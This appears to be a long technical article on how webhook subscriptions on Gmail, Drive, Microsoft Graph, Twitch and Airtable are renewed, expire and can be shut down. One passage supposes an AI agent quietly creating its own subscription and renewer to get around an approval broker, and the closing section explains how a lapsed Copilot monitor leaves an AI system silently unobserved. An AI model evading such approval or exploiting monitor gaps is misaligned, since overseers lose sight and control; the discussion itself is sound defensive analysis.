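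The Outlook connector creates its subscription automatically when a user connects a mailbox, according to Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*. If Graph sends a subscriptionRemoved message, the connector deletes its record of the subscription but keeps the mailbox's configuration. The connector then stops copying email until the user reconnects.

The Teams connector also deletes its record after a subscriptionRemoved message and waits for the user to turn the feature on again. It may never receive that message, because Microsoft's 2024 list for the event didn't include meeting transcripts. Neither connector creates a replacement automatically, so if Microsoft removes a subscription early, a person has to restart it.

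When the Outlook connector receives a "missed" event, it fetches the emails it may have missed. The Teams connector only logs the event, so the user has to request any missing transcripts individually.

### Renewal as a side effect of use

Airtable's notifications don't contain the changed data, so the receiver has to fetch a list of changes after each one. According to Airtable's *List webhook payloads*, every fetch also extends an active webhook's expiration to seven days from that moment. A receiver that fetches changes therefore renews the webhook, even if its developer wrote no renewal code.

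Suppose the accountant keeps her client list in Airtable. Her office program creates the webhook, and her cloud server fetches the changes. If she shuts down the office program, the webhook stays active as long as the server fetches changes at least once a week. To let the webhook lapse, she has to stop the server too.

She may also have to look for other programs that fetch the changes. Fetching requires only a read-only role in the database, whereas Airtable's *Refresh a webhook* requires a creator's role to renew explicitly. A colleague who can't edit the client list could therefore write a script that logs changes and accidentally extends the webhook. However, Airtable requires an access token with permission to manage webhooks, and an application that connects through OAuth, a common system for granting account access, can use only its own webhooks.

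Conversely, the webhook can expire even though every part of the system is working. If no client's details change for a week, Airtable sends no notifications, and a receiver that waits for them won't fetch anything, so the webhook expires. To prevent this, the developer needs a timer that fetches the list or renews the webhook at least once a week.

### An integration company that renews for its customers

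Some developers connect their applications to other platforms through an integration company, which may then hold the user's connection to a platform, receive the platform's notifications and renew the subscription. Pipedream's two-day Outlook timer was an example, and when it failed, the customer's trigger stopped working.

Nango describes a similar arrangement for Google Drive. The developer gives Google a Nango address as the receiver, and Nango forwards each notification to the developer's application. Nango suggests renewing the channel with a *sync*, a script that its service runs on a schedule, such as once a day. The sync creates a new channel and stops the old one.

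Nango's guide doesn't describe any check, before a renewal, that the customer's application is still running. If the accountant used an application built this way and its developer shut it down, the sync would probably keep replacing the channel every day. The accountant might never have heard of Nango, and the developer might not remember the sync.

The developer can stop the renewals by turning off the sync or deleting the connection, which is Nango's record of the link to the accountant's Drive. But Google may keep sending notifications after the connection is deleted, until the current channel expires up to seven days later. Nango recommends a script that stops the channel just before the deletion.

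If the developer doesn't do this, the application can keep receiving notifications from the deleted connection. When Nango can't match a notification to a connection, it still forwards the notification, but without a connection ID. An application that requires the ID would probably ignore the message or report an error. One that checks every user's Drive whenever any message arrives could run those checks because of a connection that no longer exists.

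### Which shutdowns let the subscription lapse?

The table assumes that nobody deletes the subscription or withdraws the permission behind it, and that nothing else is renewing it.

| Renewer | What someone switches off | Does the subscription lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| A timer inside the application | The application, including any background process | Yes |
| A timer inside the application | Only a receiver on another machine | Usually not |
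| A scheduled job that calls the application | The job or the application | Yes, unless both are running again in time to renew |
| A scheduled job that contacts the platform directly | The application | No |
| A scheduled job that contacts the platform directly | The job | Yes |
| Code that answers reminders | Only the program that created the subscription | No |
| Code that answers reminders | The code that answers them | Yes |
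| Any program that fetches the changes | Only the program that created the webhook | No, if another program fetches often enough |
| Any program that fetches the changes | Every program that fetches them | Yes |
| An integration company | The customer's application | Probably not |
| An integration company | The connection held by the company | Yes, but notifications can continue until the expiry date |

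## Does withdrawing permission end a subscription before it expires?

Withdrawing permission ends some subscriptions early, but others may continue until they expire. When a user withdraws permission, Twitch ends a subscription to private data, and Google suspends a Workspace Events subscription. Microsoft has ended some Outlook subscriptions after a password change while leaving others running. Google doesn't say what happens to a Gmail watch or a Drive channel, but the application can't renew either without permission, so notifications stop when it expires, if not sooner.

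### Two time limits on Microsoft Graph

A Graph subscription has its own expiry date, and the access token that Graph ties to it expires separately. Reauthorizing extends only the authorization, while renewing extends both. (The reauthorize request was still in Microsoft's reference in March 2026.)

Suppose the accountant's program creates a seven-day Outlook subscription at 09:00 on Monday and reauthorizes it every 45 minutes, but never renews it. If the program stops on Wednesday at 15:00, the authorization runs out by about 16:00, but the subscription record stays until the following Monday at 09:00.

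Microsoft's guides differ on what Graph does between those two times. The guide to webhooks says Graph delivers nothing once the token has expired, while the guide to lifecycle notifications says delivery may continue "for a while" before it pauses. Pipedream's timer renewed Outlook subscriptions only every two days. If notifications always stopped after an hour, that schedule would have left long gaps unless Pipedream also reauthorized between renewals. The token's expiry can't be relied on to end notifications soon after a shutdown.

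An administrator can also withdraw the application's permission to read the data. Graph then sends the application a reauthorization request. Microsoft says Graph sends this request before the permission is withdrawn, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Graph can't predict an administrator's decision. The application may fail to renew the subscription, but it can try again at any time and may succeed if it regains access. Withdrawing permission therefore seems to pause the subscription rather than delete it, and Microsoft doesn't say how soon the pause begins.

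### Password changes and disabled accounts in Outlook

In January 2019, Microsoft announced that it would end subscriptions to Outlook mail, calendars, contacts and tasks after any of three events:

- The user who created the subscription changes their password, or someone resets it.
- An administrator disables that user's account.
- The subscription is for a device that the company manages through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, and Intune marks the device as non-compliant.

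The reason in Microsoft's sample error message is an account change after the "last authorization time". The application then had to create a new subscription, which might require the user to sign in again.

At first, Graph sent the application no notice that it had removed the subscription. The first sign was a "404" error when the application next tried to renew, the same error ChenguangHe got after a calendar subscription disappeared. If the accountant's program renewed daily, notifications might have been missing for a day before the error appeared. Graph has since added the subscriptionRemoved message to report the removal.

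The 2019 rule covered only subscriptions that an application created with a *user token*, which it gets when a person signs in. Microsoft exempted those created with an *app token*, which an application gets by signing in with its own credential.

Microsoft's October 2024 guide to lifecycle notifications mentions neither the exemption nor the three events, so it isn't clear whether the exemption still applies. It probably does, because the guide says only that Graph may remove a subscription when something requires the user to sign in again, which wouldn't normally affect an application that signs in as itself.

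*How to receive lifecycle notifications for event subscriptions* describes a 2023 test in which a developer, Gentles, changed the password of a user whose calendar events a program was watching. No lifecycle notification arrived. The test doesn't settle whether withdrawing permission ends a subscription early, because Gentles didn't mention which kind of token the program used or whether the subscription had ended.

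### Why does the exemption matter for unattended software?

Unattended software often uses app tokens because nobody is there to sign in. Suppose the accountant leaves her firm, which disables her account and resets her password but keeps her mailbox open. If the invoice program used her user token, its subscription ends under the 2019 rule. With an app token, the subscription continues and can still be renewed, because the program's credential doesn't depend on her account. A customer's email to her old address could then still start a payment. To prevent this, an administrator has to withdraw the application's own permission, delete the subscription or stop the code.

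Google offers a similar arrangement through *service accounts*, which belong to an application rather than a person. In its guide to access tokens, Google tells developers not to run long jobs on a server with a user's credentials. Some organizations make users of Google's cloud services sign in again every 1 to 24 hours, and a server can't do that for them. Using a service account avoids this problem, but it also means that disabling an employee's account may not stop software the employee set up.

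### How did Twitch tie a subscription to the user's token?

Under Twitch's old webhook system, a subscription to private data couldn't outlast the user's access token. In a forum thread, *`Subscriptions` webhooks ignores lease_seconds param?*, a developer described requesting 24 hours for notifications about a channel's new subscribers. Twitch always set the lifetime to 13,549 seconds, or about three hours and 46 minutes. A webhook for new followers got the full time requested. BarryCarlyon, another forum user, explained the rule:

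**lifetime = the time requested or the time left on the token, whichever is shorter**

A user token lasted about four hours, so to stay subscribed, a program had to refresh the token and then subscribe again at least six times a day. It had to refresh first because a subscription made with an old token lasted only for the time left on that token. In *Webhook lease_seconds not consistent*, a developer requested ten days and got ten minutes.

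This made every renewal depend on the user's permission. If the user had withdrawn it, the program presumably couldn't get another token, and the subscription would end within about four hours without Twitch having to find and delete it. The subscription ended just as quickly if the program crashed. But a forgotten renewal job that still had the user's permission could keep refreshing the token and resubscribing indefinitely.

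For its current webhooks, Twitch revokes a subscription when the user withdraws permission or changes their password, and sets the subscription's status to "authorization_revoked". These webhooks must use an app token, but the user has to give the application permission first. Twitch checks that permission instead of limiting the subscription to the life of a token.

An app token lets a subscription survive a password change only if the platform doesn't also tie the subscription to a user's permission. Twitch does, so a password change ends a Twitch subscription even if the application used an app token. Under Microsoft's 2019 rule, a password change didn't end subscriptions that used app tokens.

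Withdrawing permission probably has no effect on Twitch subscriptions that never needed it. For example, an application doesn't need a broadcaster's authorization to subscribe to notifications of when they go live.

The current rule also depends on someone withdrawing permission, so it doesn't end a crashed program's subscription within hours, as the old one did.

### Workspace Events subscriptions

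Google suspends a Workspace Events subscription when a user withdraws a permission the subscription needs, or when an administrator withdraws a permission from an application in Google Chat. A suspended subscription receives no events, but its record remains until the expiry date unless someone deletes it. Google doesn't say how soon after the withdrawal it suspends the subscription.

Google also suspends the subscription if the user who authorized it loses access to the data, for example by leaving a chat space. In that case, Google says the application can't reactivate the subscription, even though the user never withdrew permission.

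### What Google leaves out about Gmail and Drive

Google's guides to Gmail and Drive notifications don't mention what happens to an existing watch or channel when the user withdraws permission. The Gmail guide describes only the seven-day expiry and the stop method, and the Drive guide describes the expiry date and a similar stop method.

Chun and Winser (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, explain that any request made with a revoked token fails. An application whose token has been revoked therefore can't renew a Gmail watch or fetch the list of changes after a notification. It can't end the watch either, because the stop request also requires permission to access the mailbox.

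Suppose the accountant withdraws the program's permission on Wednesday at 15:00, six hours after its last renewal. If Google doesn't end the watch, Gmail can keep sending notifications for another 162 hours, just as if she had shut the program down. Each notification would show the receiver that her mailbox had changed, but wouldn't include the sender or contents of any email.

A Drive channel could reveal slightly more, because notifications about a single file identify the file and may show whether its content or its sharing permissions changed. A user has to stop a channel through the application that created it, so the accountant might have to grant permission again just to send the stop request. It is safer to stop a watch or channel before withdrawing permission.

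Changing a password has a narrower effect. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password revokes the tokens of applications that can access the user's mail. It doesn't affect programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own services, even if they read mail. In 2016, Chun and Winser wrote that applications installed from Google's marketplace for businesses were also exempt.

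A new password would therefore stop most Gmail programs from renewing their watches. If the accountant's separate program for receipts had access only to Drive, it would apparently keep its permission and could continue replacing its channels. If one program did both jobs under a single grant, it would lose access to Gmail and Drive.

An application can also lose its access by accident. Applications use long-lived *refresh tokens* to get new access tokens, and Google allows each application 100 refresh tokens per user. Creating one more invalidates the oldest without warning. If a renewal job on an old server depends on that token, its renewals start to fail even though nobody has withdrawn permission.

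### Removing a user or deleting an application

Removing someone from an application may leave their permission on the platform in place. Reservio's *How to stop a former staff member's Google Calendar events from syncing* describes this problem in the company's booking software. After a business deletes a staff member from Reservio, Google may keep sending that person's calendar events, which can still appear in the business's calendar. Reservio says the former staff member has to withdraw access in their Google account, because the business can't do it for them.

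Reservio needs the user's permission to read events, so the events would stop appearing after the user withdraws access even if Google continued to send notifications. Their disappearance therefore doesn't show that Google ends the notification channel.

Developers have reported leftover notifications on other platforms too. In *How to stop oauth subscriptions*, a developer on the smart-home platform SmartThings reported still receiving events for people who had left the developer's site and whose authorization had expired. Deleting a separate test application stopped its events after about 30 seconds.

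In *HubSpot webhooks being called for uninstalled and deleted ouath app*, a user of HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, uninstalled an old application from a test environment and deleted it, but HubSpot kept sending notifications with the old application's ID. The receiver rejected them because their signatures didn't match the new application's secret. This is one user's report and may describe a fault rather than intended behavior, but Twitch also warns that notifications can continue after a developer deletes an application.

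### Which withdrawals take effect before the expiry date?

| What happens | Existing subscription | Next renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Password change, Outlook, user token | Microsoft ends it, under the 2019 rule | Fails |
| Password change, Outlook, app token | Continues, if the exemption still holds | Succeeds |
| Administrator withdraws the application's permission, Graph | Eventually pauses | May fail |
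| User withdraws permission or changes password, private Twitch data | Twitch ends it | None needed; a new subscription request fails |
| User withdraws permission, Workspace Events | Google suspends it | Google doesn't say; reactivation requires permission |
| User withdraws permission, Gmail or Drive | Google doesn't say | Fails |
| Password change, application with access only to Drive | Apparently continues | Apparently succeeds |

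Restoring permission can also restart notifications. On Graph, delivery resumes once the application reauthorizes or renews a paused subscription. A suspended Workspace Events subscription keeps its original expiry date. If a user withdrew permission on the second day of seven and restored it on the fourth, the application could reactivate the subscription for the remaining three days. On Twitch, the old subscription does not restart. According to a reply in *EventSub Revoke after password reset*, the application gets a "403" error if it tries to subscribe again before the user has given permission.

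A forgotten renewal job could restart a Gmail watch. Chun and Winser advise developers to suspend such background jobs when a token stops working, until the user authorizes the application again. If the accountant later signs in to the program just to look up an old invoice, she may give the job a working token, and the job's next request would start another seven-day watch.

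## Why delete subscriptions explicitly if they expire anyway?

Deleting a subscription explicitly usually takes one request and can end it within minutes instead of days. Platforms still need expiry dates because programs that crash or lose their records never send that request. In *A Comparison of Hard-State and Soft-State Signaling Protocols* (2007), Ji, Ge and colleagues compared expiry with explicit removal in computer networks and described engineers' understanding of the choice as "mostly anecdotal (and, occasionally, religious)".

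### What explicit removal adds to expiry

The model has two machines, one of which asks the other to keep a record. In the accountant's case, these would be her computer and Google's server. The record is *soft state* if the server discards it unless the computer keeps refreshing it, and *hard state* if the server keeps it until the computer asks for its removal. Ji and colleagues compared five arrangements:

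| Arrangement | How the computer sets up the record | How the record ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pure soft state | One message, then regular refreshes | Timeout |
| Soft state with explicit removal | One message, then regular refreshes | A removal message, or a timeout if the message gets lost |
| Soft state with reliable setup | A message repeated until the server confirms it, then refreshes | Timeout |
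| Soft state with reliable setup and removal | A message repeated until the server confirms it, then refreshes | A removal message repeated until the server confirms it, or a timeout |
| Hard state | A message repeated until the server confirms it, with no refreshes | A removal message repeated until the server confirms it |

The main measure is the *inconsistency ratio*, the fraction of time for which the two machines have different versions of the record or only one of them has it. After the computer has finished, the server may still hold an "orphaned" record, which is the accountant's problem with Gmail.

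Feldmann's lecture slides, *Data Networks*, give settings for an example based on the file-sharing service Kazaa. A session lasts 30 minutes on average. The computer refreshes the record every five seconds, and the server discards it after 15 seconds without a refresh. The contents change every 20 seconds, and the network loses 2% of messages.

With these settings, a record under pure soft state outlasts its session by roughly 15 seconds. With explicit removal, the record lasts that long only when the network loses the removal message, which happens 2% of the time, so the average falls to about 0.3 seconds plus the time the message takes to arrive. An average session already involves one setup message, 90 updates and 360 refreshes, so one removal message increases the total from 451 to 452, or about 0.2%.

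Using the full model, Ji and colleagues also found that explicit removal makes soft state substantially more consistent and adds little traffic. When they also made the setup, update and removal messages reliable, soft state did about as well as hard state, and sometimes better.

By the same calculation, deletion cuts more time from a Gmail watch that is renewed daily. Without deletion, notifications continue for an average of 156 hours after the program stops. If deletion worked 98% of the time, the average would be about three hours. Most watches would end within minutes, but one in 50 would still last six or seven days.

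Crashes limit this saving. If one shutdown in ten were a crash, the average would be at least 15.6 hours, even if every deletion request succeeded.

Deletion matters most for short jobs. If a program creates a Gmail watch for a ten-minute task and never deletes it, the watch lasts for almost seven days after the task ends.

*A Comparative Study of SIP Overload Control Algorithms* (2012) says the model assumes a stable network with no sudden surge in demand. But Lui, Misra and Rubenstein, in *On the Robustness of Soft State Protocols*, argued that real conditions are unpredictable. They accepted that a designer who knows the conditions can always make hard state perform better than soft state, but found that hard state's performance degrades faster when conditions change.

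In one example, a server has room for 32 connections, and attackers open connections and leave without closing them. When attacks made up 10% of the traffic, a server that waited a long time before discarding silent connections turned away nearly 30% of requests. A server with a timeout 100 times shorter turned away far fewer, even when attacks made up 30% of the traffic. Unlike a timeout, explicit removal relies on whoever created the record to cooperate.

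Some network protocols use both timeouts and explicit removal. Carle and Grothoff (2012), in *Master Course Computer Networks*, give the example of IGMP, which computers use to join and leave groups that receive the same transmission. Version 1 relied on timeouts, and versions 2 and 3 added explicit removal.

### Who can find and delete a subscription?

A program that has lost the ID of a Graph subscription can ask Graph for a list. Microsoft limits what each caller can see:

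| Caller | Subscriptions in the list |
|---|---|
| An application acting for a signed-in user | Those it created for that user |
| An application acting as itself | Those it created for itself or for any user in the organization |
| An application with the Subscription.Read.All permission, acting for an ordinary user | Those that any application created for that user |
| An application with the same permission, acting for a Global Administrator | Those that any application created for any user in the organization |

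The accountant's program can therefore find its own leftover subscriptions without extra permission. To see those of other applications, it needs the Subscription.Read.All permission, which an administrator must consent to, according to the Graph permissions reference page *Subscription.Read.All*.

That permission covers only reading. An administrator who finds another application's leftover subscription probably has to delete it through that application or revoke the application's access. Each record in the list identifies the application.

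A program should also read the whole list before concluding that no subscriptions are left. Graph may split the results into several pages. A developer on Microsoft's developer forum described getting an empty first page with a link to the next one, even though Graph returned the subscription when the developer requested it by ID.

A program that has lost its records can still stop a Gmail watch, because the stop request needs no ID. Google's guide doesn't describe a way to check whether a watch is active. Sending another watch request would be a poor test, because it would start the watch again.

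The developer may also be able to withdraw Gmail's right to publish to the Pub/Sub topic. That should stop notifications for every mailbox that uses the topic, without any user's permission. Google doesn't present this as a way to end a watch, so it is an inference from the setup instructions.

Drive subscriptions are the hardest of the three to delete, because a program that has lost the two IDs it needs for a stop request can't get a list of its subscriptions from Google.

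Suppose the accountant's program was watching a file of receipts when it crashed, and the only copy of the IDs was in its memory. She may still be able to recover them by restarting the receiver and editing the file. Drive should then send a notification with both IDs in its headers, which she can use to stop the channel. Google doesn't suggest this, but it follows from how the notifications work.

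It won't help if she has lost control of the receiver's address. It also won't help if the developer has deleted the application's registration, because Google lets a user stop a channel only through the application that created it. In either case, she can count only on the subscription expiring.

The rule is looser if a service account created the channel. Any user of the same application can then stop it, so a colleague could clean up after an employee who had left.

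Developers can also make stray channels easier to trace by labeling them. A Drive watch request can include a label of up to 256 characters, which Drive includes in every notification. If the label names the program and the job that created the channel, anyone who reads the receiver's log can see where an unwanted notification came from.

### An orderly shutdown

An orderly shutdown has to prevent new renewals before it deletes anything. The following order is based on the platforms' documented rules, though none of them publishes it as a procedure:

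1. Disable every renewer, including scheduled jobs, code that answers reminders and any integration company's timer. Let any renewal already in progress finish.
2. Set the receiver to accept and log notifications without acting on them.
3. Collect subscription IDs from the platform's list, the program's records and the receiver's log, and delete every subscription.
4. Retry any deletion that fails, and keep the credentials until all of them have succeeded.
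5. Withdraw the application's permission.
6. Wait for the longest lifetime that a missed subscription could have.
7. Check the log for late notifications.

If the code is doing damage, such as paying false invoices, the owner should stop that code before anything else.

The receiver should stay on, because a receiver that is off can't reveal a forgotten subscription. It should also keep returning success codes, because Drive may resend a notification after certain server errors, and the repeats make the log harder to interpret.

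Withdrawing permission before waiting for the subscriptions to expire stops some renewers that the owner missed. On Gmail and Drive, a forgotten job that relies on the same permission can no longer renew, but a job can still renew if it has its own credentials or uses a service account whose access comes from elsewhere.

The wait covers subscriptions that nobody found in step 3. It lasts seven days for Gmail and up to 29 days and nine hours for OneDrive, counted from the last possible renewal. Matta (2012), in *Management of Protocol State*, describes a similar wait in TCP. After closing a connection, a computer keeps a record of it for at least twice the longest time a packet can survive in the network. This allows time for the computer to deal with a lost closing message and for stray packets to disappear.

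### How to read a late notification

A notification that arrives after deletion may be an old one. Pub/Sub attaches a publication time to each message, so the accountant can tell when Gmail published it. If Gmail published the message before the stop request, or within a few minutes afterwards, Pub/Sub was probably slow to deliver it. If Gmail published it two days later, the watch is active again.

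Graph and Drive notifications include the subscription's expiry date, which can reveal a forgotten renewer. Suppose the accountant disables every renewer she knows about at 15:00 on Wednesday. On Friday afternoon, a Drive notification arrives with an expiry date of 09:00 the following Friday. If Drive's maximum channel lifetime is still seven days, something must have created that channel at or after 09:00 this Friday, after she thought renewal had stopped.

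An empty log is weak evidence if nothing has changed in the mailbox or folder. Before withdrawing permission, she can send herself an email or add a test file to see whether a notification arrives. She should repeat the test after the wait.

### What happens if the steps are out of order?

If the accountant withdraws permission before a watch or channel is stopped, she may have to grant it again to stop it. If the developer has also deleted the application's registration, even granting permission again won't let her stop a Drive channel.

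An owner may have good reason to withdraw permission immediately, for example if someone has stolen the credentials. This cuts off access to the data, but some leftover notifications will still arrive. For Gmail this is usually worthwhile, because the notifications reveal so little. Graph notifications that carry data reveal more until they stop.

Overlooking a renewer can undo a deletion. Suppose the accountant stops her Gmail watch at 15:00 on Wednesday but misses a job that runs at 09:00 every day. The stop appears to have worked for 18 hours, until the job starts a new seven-day watch on Thursday morning. Similarly, a forgotten Drive job creates a new channel with an ID that isn't on her list.

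On Graph, a forgotten job can do this only if it creates a replacement when a renewal fails.

### Could renewal depend on outside approval?

The shutdown procedure works only if the owner finds every renewer or removes the permission each one relies on. Another approach is to make renewal require regular approval from someone outside the application, so that if people forget about the application, its subscriptions eventually expire.

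Suppose a separate service, called a broker, holds the credentials and sends all the renewals. The accountant approves the invoice program for 30 days at a time, and the broker renews the program's Gmail watch only while an approval is in force. If she forgets about the program, the approval expires and the broker stops renewing the watch.

The broker might renew the watch just before the approval ends. If A is the length of the approval and L is the subscription's lifetime, then:

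**longest time from the last approval to the last notification = A + L**

For this Gmail watch, that is 37 days. The broker can reduce it to about 30 by sending a stop request when the approval ends. On Graph, the broker can request expiry dates no later than the end of the approval, much as Twitch once limited subscriptions to the life of the user's token. Graph's 45-minute minimum could then keep a subscription active slightly past the end of the approval.

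If the broker crashes, renewals stop, which is the safe outcome. But the broker also can't send the stop request, so a Gmail watch could continue for up to seven days.

It is harder to keep the application from going around the broker. On Graph, permission to read mail also allows a program to create a mail subscription, so a program with its own access to the mailbox can subscribe without approval. An AI agent with that access and the ability to schedule jobs could set up both a subscription and a renewer during an ordinary task. To prevent this, the broker would have to fetch the mail too and never give the application a token that works directly on Graph.

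WebSub tests the receiver at each renewal, which could serve the same purpose without a broker. If someone other than the application's developer controls the receiver, they can refuse the renewal and let the subscription expire.

Approval also has to come from someone who is paying attention. If the accountant is on holiday when the 30 days run out, she loses notifications she wanted. If she has a script approve the program every month instead, the script becomes another renewer that she has to remember to switch off.

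## What survives an expired subscription, and what breaks when a wanted one lapses?

When a subscription expires, the platform stops sending notifications. The application still has permission to access the data, so it can subscribe again and usually fetch the changes it missed. A lapse can cut off notifications that people still need, because the platform can't distinguish an abandoned subscription from one whose renewer has broken.

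### Restarting on day ten

The accountant's program last renewed its Gmail watch at 09:00 on a Wednesday, and she shut the program down at 15:00 that day. The watch lapsed the following Wednesday. Suppose she restarts the program that Saturday, ten days after the shutdown. The program has saved its last *history ID*, the number Gmail uses to mark a mailbox's state.

1. The program uses its grant to get a new access token.
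2. It sends a watch request, and Gmail starts a new seven-day watch. The reply includes the mailbox's current history ID, which the program must not save over the old one.
3. Gmail immediately sends a notification, as it does after every successful watch request.
4. The program responds in its usual way, by requesting every change since the saved ID.
5. It fetches the new emails, files the invoices and, if it also makes payments, pays them.

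The program can process every email that arrived during the gap even if its developer never wrote code for catching up. With 30 emails a day, two of them invoices, it would find about 300 emails, including about 20 invoices. If the accountant had paid some of those invoices by hand in the meantime, the program could pay them again.

Pub/Sub couldn't fill the gap alone, because Gmail stopped publishing notifications when the watch lapsed late on day six. Pub/Sub keeps messages for seven days by default, so on day ten it would still have the notifications from day three until the lapse.

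Step 4 may fail because the saved ID is ten days old. History records are typically available for at least a week and often longer, according to Google's *Synchronize clients with Gmail*, but in rare cases an ID may be valid for only a few hours, according to Google's reference for the request. If the ID is too old, Gmail returns a "404" error and the program has to do a full synchronization, which means listing the messages in the mailbox, fetching as many as it needs, and saving the newest message's history ID for next time. The program also needs a record of the messages it has already handled so that it doesn't file an invoice twice.

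All of this depends on the grant, which the lapse doesn't affect. If the accountant wants the program to stay off, she can withdraw the grant. She might have to authorize the program again if its credential has expired in the meantime.

Other software can resume in much the same way. OpenClaw registers its Gmail watch whenever it starts, but it seems to skip the emails it missed. Unique says its Outlook connector has a "reconnect_inbox" tool that replaces an expired subscription and starts a full mailbox sync. The connector provides its tools to AI assistants, so an assistant could apparently restore a lapsed subscription itself.

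### How far back can a program catch up?

| Data | What the program saves | How long it can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | A history ID | Usually at least a week, rarely only a few hours |
| Google Drive | A page token | The token doesn't expire |
| Outlook, through Graph | A delta link | No fixed limit |
| Users and groups, through Graph | A delta link | Seven days |
| Airtable | The webhook's ID | Seven days after the webhook expires |

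Drive's page token marks a position in the list of changes. Google's reference says the token doesn't expire, but the same page doesn't say how long Google keeps the changes.

On Graph, a program uses a *delta query* to catch up on changes it missed. The first query returns the current items and a *delta link*, which is a web address. When the program later requests that address, Graph returns the changes since the first query and a new link. A subscription doesn't create this link, so the program must have run a delta query before it stopped.

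For Outlook, Microsoft keeps the information behind delta links in a cache and deletes the oldest entries when the cache is full. Vijay (2026), in *Delta Token Expiry on Microsoft Graph Mailbox Delta Query*, asked how long a link would last. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that no period was guaranteed and that even a fairly recent link could stop working. They advised running delta queries regularly to reduce the risk, which a program can't do while it is switched off.

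The limit for users and groups is clearer. Microsoft's *Duration of change tracking tokens for identity and education resources* (2020) announced that it would drop from 30 days to seven. A subscription to the same data can last 29 days, so a program's delta link can expire while its subscription is still active. A program that runs the query only after notifications will lose its link this way if nothing changes for more than a week. Running the query every few days would prevent this.

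If Graph rejects a delta link, the program has to synchronize everything again. This returns the current data but not a full history of changes, so an email that arrived and was permanently deleted during the gap won't appear.

A program can read an Airtable webhook's past changes for seven days after the webhook expires. Airtable disables the webhook at expiry, so changes made after that are probably missing from the list. If the accountant's client-list program stopped just after a renewal and restarted on day ten, it could get the changes from the first seven days but would have to compare the tables to find any from the last three.

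These limits apply to the list of changes, but the data itself may be available for much longer. Microsoft (2019) suggested that an application could recover from a gap by requesting items created or modified since its last notification. The program can therefore still retrieve a six-month-old invoice if it is in the accountant's Outlook inbox, however old the program's delta link is.

An integration company may set its own limit on resending missed notifications. Nylas resends those missed while an account was disconnected, but only if the gap was shorter than 72 hours. For longer gaps, it tells the customer to search for messages by date.

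### Renewals that fail

Pipedream's Google Drive trigger is an example of a renewal going wrong on a subscription somebody needs. In a thread on Pipedream's forum, *Why Has the Google Drive Trigger Stopped Monitoring New Files*, a user reported that a workflow had stopped detecting new files one evening and that unprocessed files were now accumulating in the folder.

A Pipedream developer suspected the renewal code, which reused the old channel's ID. The April 2024 fix didn't repair existing triggers, so the user had to create a new one to get the corrected code.

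The reused ID may not have been the whole explanation. The developer wasn't fully sure of the diagnosis, and a later message in the thread said it still wasn't clear why the old trigger had stopped. When someone reported the problem again that July, user-1 (2024), on Pipedream's forum, first looked at the April fix because the symptoms resembled a fault in Pipedream's own renewal code, but then found that Google was having an outage.

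Pipedream's Outlook trigger failed in a different way in July 2026, when its timer kept trying to renew a subscription that no longer existed. According to the user's post, the last event arrived at about 19:02 on 15 July, and renewals failed at 08:18 on 17 July and again on 19 July. The first recorded error came about 37 hours after the last event, and the timer couldn't have revealed the problem much sooner because it ran only every two days.

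Even a correct renewal request can fail. In *Outlook Webhook Subscription Renewal*, Babar (2026) reported a "503 Service Unavailable" error from Graph while renewing an Outlook subscription on 15 May. A program that retries after such an error may succeed a few minutes later, but one that waits for its next scheduled renewal could lose the subscription.

### When a live subscription goes silent

Notifications can also stop while the subscription is still active. In the 2024 Gmail case described earlier, they stopped for almost 18 hours, until the next daily renewal, although the watch had most of its seven days left. The same user reported another failure that August, which caused the company to miss a business report.

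In March 2026, Melendez Armella reported in *Microsoft Graph Webhook Subscriptions* that notifications from a support mailbox had repeatedly stopped for an hour to an hour and a half. Emails were still arriving, and Graph listed the subscription as active and sent no lifecycle notification of a problem. Delivery resumed each time without any action by the developer. Some direct requests to Graph during these gaps were slow or failed, which suggests a fault at Microsoft's end. A forum moderator had seen several similar reports but had no access to Microsoft's internal systems.

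On 27 July, Gmail notifications stopped for about 40 minutes for every inbox one company was watching. According to the company's post, *Google Pub/Sub stops pushing events*, the watches hadn't expired and emails were still arriving. Pub/Sub had stored no messages and attempted no deliveries, so the delay was probably between Gmail and Pub/Sub. The whole backlog then arrived in about 40 seconds.

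These reports come from users, but an integration company has reported a wider failure. Nylas' *Temporary workaround in place for Microsoft Graph API issue* (2025) described errors in Graph's calendar service that June, and delayed or failed notifications for some Microsoft accounts. Nylas introduced a workaround while it waited for Microsoft to fix the cause.

Missing or late notifications can look like a lapse even when the subscription hasn't expired. In *Google drive watch channel not sending updates anymore*, several developers said their Drive channels had stopped sending updates, and someone replied that channels expire and need renewing. That might explain some of the cases, but one developer received the "sync" message as soon as the channel started and then got no changes, or got them very late, which expiry doesn't explain.

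These failures make a lack of new log entries weaker evidence that a program has been switched off. Suppose the accountant stops her Gmail watch, sends herself a test email and sees no notification for half an hour. The watch may have ended, or notifications may be delayed, as they were in July 2026. She should wait longer and repeat the test before concluding that the watch is gone.

### What happens when a monitor's subscription lapses?

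Some organizations use notifications to monitor an AI system. Microsoft Graph can notify a program whenever an employee sends Copilot a prompt or Copilot responds, and the notification can include the text. A security team could use this to check whether employees are pasting confidential client records into prompts, or whether Copilot is revealing documents to the wrong people.

These subscriptions last at most three days. If the monitor renews its subscription daily and the renewer fails, notifications end 48 to 72 hours after the failure, 60 on average. Copilot keeps working. The team's screen shows no new warnings, as it would if nobody had done anything wrong.

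A shorter subscription lifetime is safer for the accountant's abandoned invoice program because unwanted notifications end sooner. But it also leaves the AI system unobserved sooner if a monitor's renewer breaks.

A Copilot subscription that lasts longer than an hour must include an address for lifecycle notifications, so Graph can send the monitor reminders to renew it. But the reminders won't help if the program that handles them has failed. In October 2024, Microsoft's list of resources that support "missed" and "subscriptionRemoved" messages didn't include Copilot interactions. Unless Microsoft has since added them, a monitor may get no message when Graph drops notifications or removes the subscription.

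Microsoft allows each application only one subscription that covers a whole organization's Copilot interactions, so two copies of a monitor that share an application registration can't each have their own. A backup monitor with a separate registration could have its own subscription, and it would keep working if someone accidentally withdrew the first application's permission.

After a lapse, the monitor can request past interactions from Graph. Microsoft's example retrieves one user's interactions at a time, so the monitor may have to repeat the request for every employee. Microsoft warns that this history omits personal accounts and AI services that don't save their interactions to it. If the team learns on Friday that someone exposed a client's records on Tuesday, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

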